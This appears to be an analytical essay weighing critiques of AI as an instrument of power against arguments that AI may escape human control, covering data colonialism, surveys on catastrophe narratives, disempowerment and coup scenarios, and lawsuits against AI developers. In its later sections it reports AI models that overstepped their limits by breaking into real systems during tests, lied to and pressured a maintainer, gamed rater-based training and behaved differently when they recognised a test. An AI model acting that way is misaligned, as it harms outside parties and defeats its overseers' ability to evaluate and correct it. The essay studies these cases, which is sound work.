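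The communications scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who have developed the idea of "data colonialism" for almost a decade, published a reply on 1 December in *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (Couldry and Mejias 2026). They define colonialism as a drive to seize vast assets around the world for the benefit of an elite, together with a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. Their evidence of this drive includes the training of language models on almost everything that writers, artists and musicians create, and the land and natural resources that AI infrastructure consumes. They agree with Slobodian that capitalism still organises the world economy, but say they are tracing how colonialism led to its present form.

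Couldry and Mejias are right that a comparison can be useful even if the present is not "a cheap copy of the past", but their two principles are too broad to settle the dispute. A multinational that bought up farmland, evicted the tenants and saw this as progress would satisfy both, and Slobodian could call it capitalism. It would help their case to identify a feature that AI companies share with colonial powers but not with other large businesses.

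### What other kinds of evidence can show

Other work in critical AI studies, the research on AI's politics, labour and use of natural resources, uses evidence that is easier to check. Couldry and Mejias rely heavily on historical comparison. For example, they liken the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading to the Requerimiento, a declaration in which Spanish conquerors demanded submission from Indigenous people who could not understand it. A reader can examine such a comparison and find its flaws, as Slobodian does when he objects that colonised people could hardly overlook their subordination, whereas most users never notice the collection of their data.

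Matteo Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (2023) makes a narrower historical claim, that AI grew out of attempts to automate labour and is modelled more on how people organised work than on the brain. Charles Babbage, for instance, designed his calculating engines to take over arithmetic that managers had already divided into simple steps for human clerks. Historians can check this kind of claim against designs, letters and business records. *Calculating Empires* has columns for human computers, algorithms and hardware, which show that these histories overlap but do not establish that one caused another.

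Julian Posada's 2026 study of data work, the labelling and sorting of material for AI systems, draws on 38 interviews. Interviews can reveal how workers experience low pay or an unexplained rejection, and an interviewee, unlike an icon on a map, can tell the researcher that a theory is wrong. But 38 people cannot represent a worldwide workforce, and interviews about present-day jobs reveal little about where the system came from.

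Roopika Risam's *Data Empire* (2026) is closer to the map in subject, since it also connects data with empire. It differs partly in form, because a writer has to put a connection into a sentence, and the verb commits her to saying whether one thing caused another or merely resembled it. Crawford and Joler can leave that open by placing two items side by side.

In return, the map offers breadth. It can show what was happening in prisons, telegraphy, mental testing and border control in the same decade, which would otherwise take many specialist books, and it can reveal coincidences that a specialist in any one field would miss. Joler seems to value it for this. Revista ZUM quotes him as saying "You think with the map", and he regards mapping as a method of research rather than a way to present finished results. On that view, the path from museum collections to AI datasets is a lead for someone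 to follow in the archives.

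## Is the main danger who controls AI, or that no one will?

If AI is an infrastructure of power, as Crawford and Joler argue, the danger lies with the people who run it. Many researchers in AI safety, the research and policy work to prevent severe harm from AI systems, worry instead about loss of control. This is a situation in which AI systems pursue unintended goals and people, including their owners, can no longer correct or stop them.

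### Crawford on superintelligence, agents and war

In her 2016 New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, Crawford called the fear of superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people, "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". That fear had attracted millions of dollars, while developers were building discrimination into systems already in use. One of her examples was software that American judges used to assess whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica had found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend twice as often as white defendants. Outsiders could not find out why because the company kept its formulas secret.

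In the essay's closing lines, which Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men". She suggested that the biggest threat to them was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", but that people who already faced bias had immediate threats to deal with. This may explain who was talking about superintelligence in 2016, but their fear could still be well founded.

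Crawford treats catastrophe as real. In her and Joler's 2023 podcast interview, she said that "the end of the world just keeps happening", and mentioned Australia's genocidal treatment of its Indigenous peoples. She doesn't object to long-term thinking either, and gave her 2025 talk *Mapping Empires* for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes it. She argues that people with power over others have usually caused the catastrophes.

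At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026, Crawford asked her audience to imagine agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, on the battlefield (Ahmed, 2026, *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*). She described a "shell game", which she calls accountability laundering, in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can all say that nobody yet knows who is responsible. She wants accountability forensics, systems that trace decisions to their source, and expects regulators to demand a clear chain of responsibility.

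An autonomous weapon illustrates her case. A government orders it, a company sells it and an officer decides where to use it. If it kills the wrong people, blaming "the AI" helps all three avoid responsibility.

### Christiano on goals nobody chose

The argument that the main danger is losing control of AI starts with how developers train it. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), helped to develop a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that rate highly. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained the method's weakness in talks in Toronto in November 2026. It rewards answers that score highly, whether or not they really help. A capable system may find unwanted ways to raise its score, such as deceiving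 the raters.

This argument applies no matter who owns the system. A workers' cooperative or a health ministry using the same method would have the same problem. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because their work becomes harder for people to check. Hinton compared this to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult.

Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that a private citizen or even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

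That figure is a personal judgement, and nobody has a track record of forecasting events like this. But it is hard to dismiss as marketing, as people often do with talk of all-powerful AI, because Christiano hopes governments will slow AI development even though he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Crawford's complaint about distraction became common. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on risk assessment, criticises that position. The best direct test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people.

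The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

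The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. "Not significant" means a result did not pass the usual statistical test after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
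| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, narrowly not significant | +0.11, not significant |

The drop of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones after reading about catastrophe. So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make the public care less about bias or lost jobs.

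This leaves much of Crawford's original claim untested, because it was not mainly about the public. In *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), she and the law professor Ryan Calo argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. People can worry about both, but foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure effects on funding or lawmaking.

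A better test would compare the share of AI research grants and committee hearings devoted to discrimination, labour and surveillance before and after May 2023. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that month ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The share matters more than the total because ChatGPT was drawing attention to every aspect of AI at the time.

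Warnings of extinction may do little to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced sustained public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear a takeover have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

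### Are AI systems only instruments of their owners?

Crawford told her Barcelona audience that agents are completely different from human intelligence, calling them "statistical probability at scale". That is a fair description of how a language model produces text, but we can't tell from it whether the model will do what its owner wants. A system that chooses every word by probability can still break into a computer. Crawford then asked what agents are doing and how people can track it, which safety researchers also ask.

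In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, which required a model to retrieve data from a fictional target. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected. Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard for such tests.

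In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to cause harm to complete a task. In the case that worried Anthropic most, researchers re-ran the model from points in the original test and added clearer signs that the setting was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until they gave it unambiguous evidence, and then it stopped.

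Someone who shares Crawford's view can point out that many human decisions led to the break-ins. Anthropic chose to build the models and test them without safeguards, and its contractor left the connection open. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Blame could be shifted among the developer, the contractor and the model, so this could easily become the shell game Crawford describes. Anthropic was also investigating itself, although it has since given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records and staff.

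Safety researchers can reply that nobody at Anthropic or its partner wanted a model to attack a real company. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the training, and it had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release. That is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems do only what their owners intend, but much weaker evidence against the view that AI serves its owners' interests, because a company can occasionally lose control of a product and still profit from it.

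The incidents also fall well short of a takeover. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no cooperation between models and no attempts to conceal their actions. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute gives more reason to worry about concealment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a Claude model, with internet access deliberately turned on, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Christiano told his Toronto audience that the model had lied to a software maintainer and used a fake user to put pressure on them. Even so, the model was trying to complete its assigned task.

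Later models may help settle the question. When Anthropic re-created one of its own incidents, the model that most worried the company was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. If that rate keeps falling as models become more capable, the problem will look like a defect that engineers can fix. The case that loss of control is the main danger will be much stronger if models start to pursue the same unwanted goal across unrelated tasks, or resist correction.

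But the tests may be misleading. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. In Anthropic's re-creation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

### Do five centuries of empire predict what AI will do?

Crawford and Joler expect AI to continue an old pattern in which technology helps rulers centralise power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think the future could be worse than that. States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and businesses have needed them as workers and customers. This has given even people without a vote some leverage, since they could strike, desert or refuse to pay. If AI can do people's work, governments and companies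 will have less reason to keep them healthy, educated or content.

In this scenario, people lose most of their influence over the economy and the state as companies and ministries replace their staff with AI. Each company or ministry may be acting sensibly on its own, and no machine has to rebel. A history of strikes and revolts, which Crawford and Joler left for another map, would best show how much people's leverage has mattered.

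The Echo map shows that AI still depends on human labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens if machines eventually do the work of miners and data labellers too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. The objection has some force. In the version in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), people lose their jobs to AI until they can no longer afford basic necessities. Companies that sell to the public would lose their customers well before that, and might then have less money to invest in AI. Governments and companies that mostly buy from one another could carry on for longer.

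Oil states offer a partial test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because their governments can fund themselves with revenue that requires few workers. If these governments have generally been less responsive to their citizens than governments that depend on taxes, that would support the argument. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, suggests that good institutions can make a difference.

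In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more deliberate route to concentrated power. They treat the concentration of economic, political or military power in a few hands as a safety problem. A coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could replace those people would remove this obstacle, especially if a developer had made the systems loyal to one leader, openly or in secret.

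The two dangers differ most clearly in the case of a perfectly obedient AI, which would solve the problem of control but make a coup easier. They could also reinforce each other, because a leader who used AI to seize power would have to give it a great deal of authority while removing people who might have kept it in check. Christiano said that a person on the street may be unable to tell whether a problem was caused by AI itself or by a government or company abusing it.

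### Do the remedies conflict?

Crawford's concerns lead towards disclosure, labour and environmental rules, and clear liability, while Christiano's lead towards technical alignment, testing and slower development. Neither set of remedies can replace the other. Even if an Echo did exactly what its user wanted, it would still need metals from dangerous mines. A company could also pay every miner well and still build a model it couldn't control.

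Liability works only if someone is left to sue and someone else can pay. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that in November 2026 Anthropic told potential investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover. Protection against a disaster on that scale has to come mostly from prevention.

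The complaint comes from a lawsuit that combines both approaches. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that on 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Their evidence includes warnings from the companies' own leaders, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

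Suing fits Crawford's demand for accountability, because the nonprofits name companies and ask a court to judge them. But the remedy they want, stopping the companies from developing more advanced models, is closer to what Christiano hopes for. A ruling could show whether a law about business practices can be applied to a danger that lies mostly in the future.

Lawsuits by American states connect present and future harms even more directly, and in these cases, at least, concern about catastrophe has not drawn attention away from present harms. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal reports that they want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Florida had already sued over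 harm to children, and in September it asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

The remedies conflict in some areas. Keeping the most capable models in a few well-guarded companies makes theft and misuse less likely but gives those companies more power. Expensive safety tests favour businesses that can afford them. A pause needs governments strong enough to enforce it, and much of *Calculating Empires* is about how governments have used such power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest checking models for secret loyalties and giving several parties access to the most powerful systems, so that no group can use them alone.

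A legal duty to report serious incidents would be easier for both sides to support. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching its own records and chose to publish them, but another company could keep such incidents secret. Mandatory reports, with access for outside investigators, would help trace responsibility, as Crawford wants. They would also give safety researchers evidence of how models behave when a test goes wrong.
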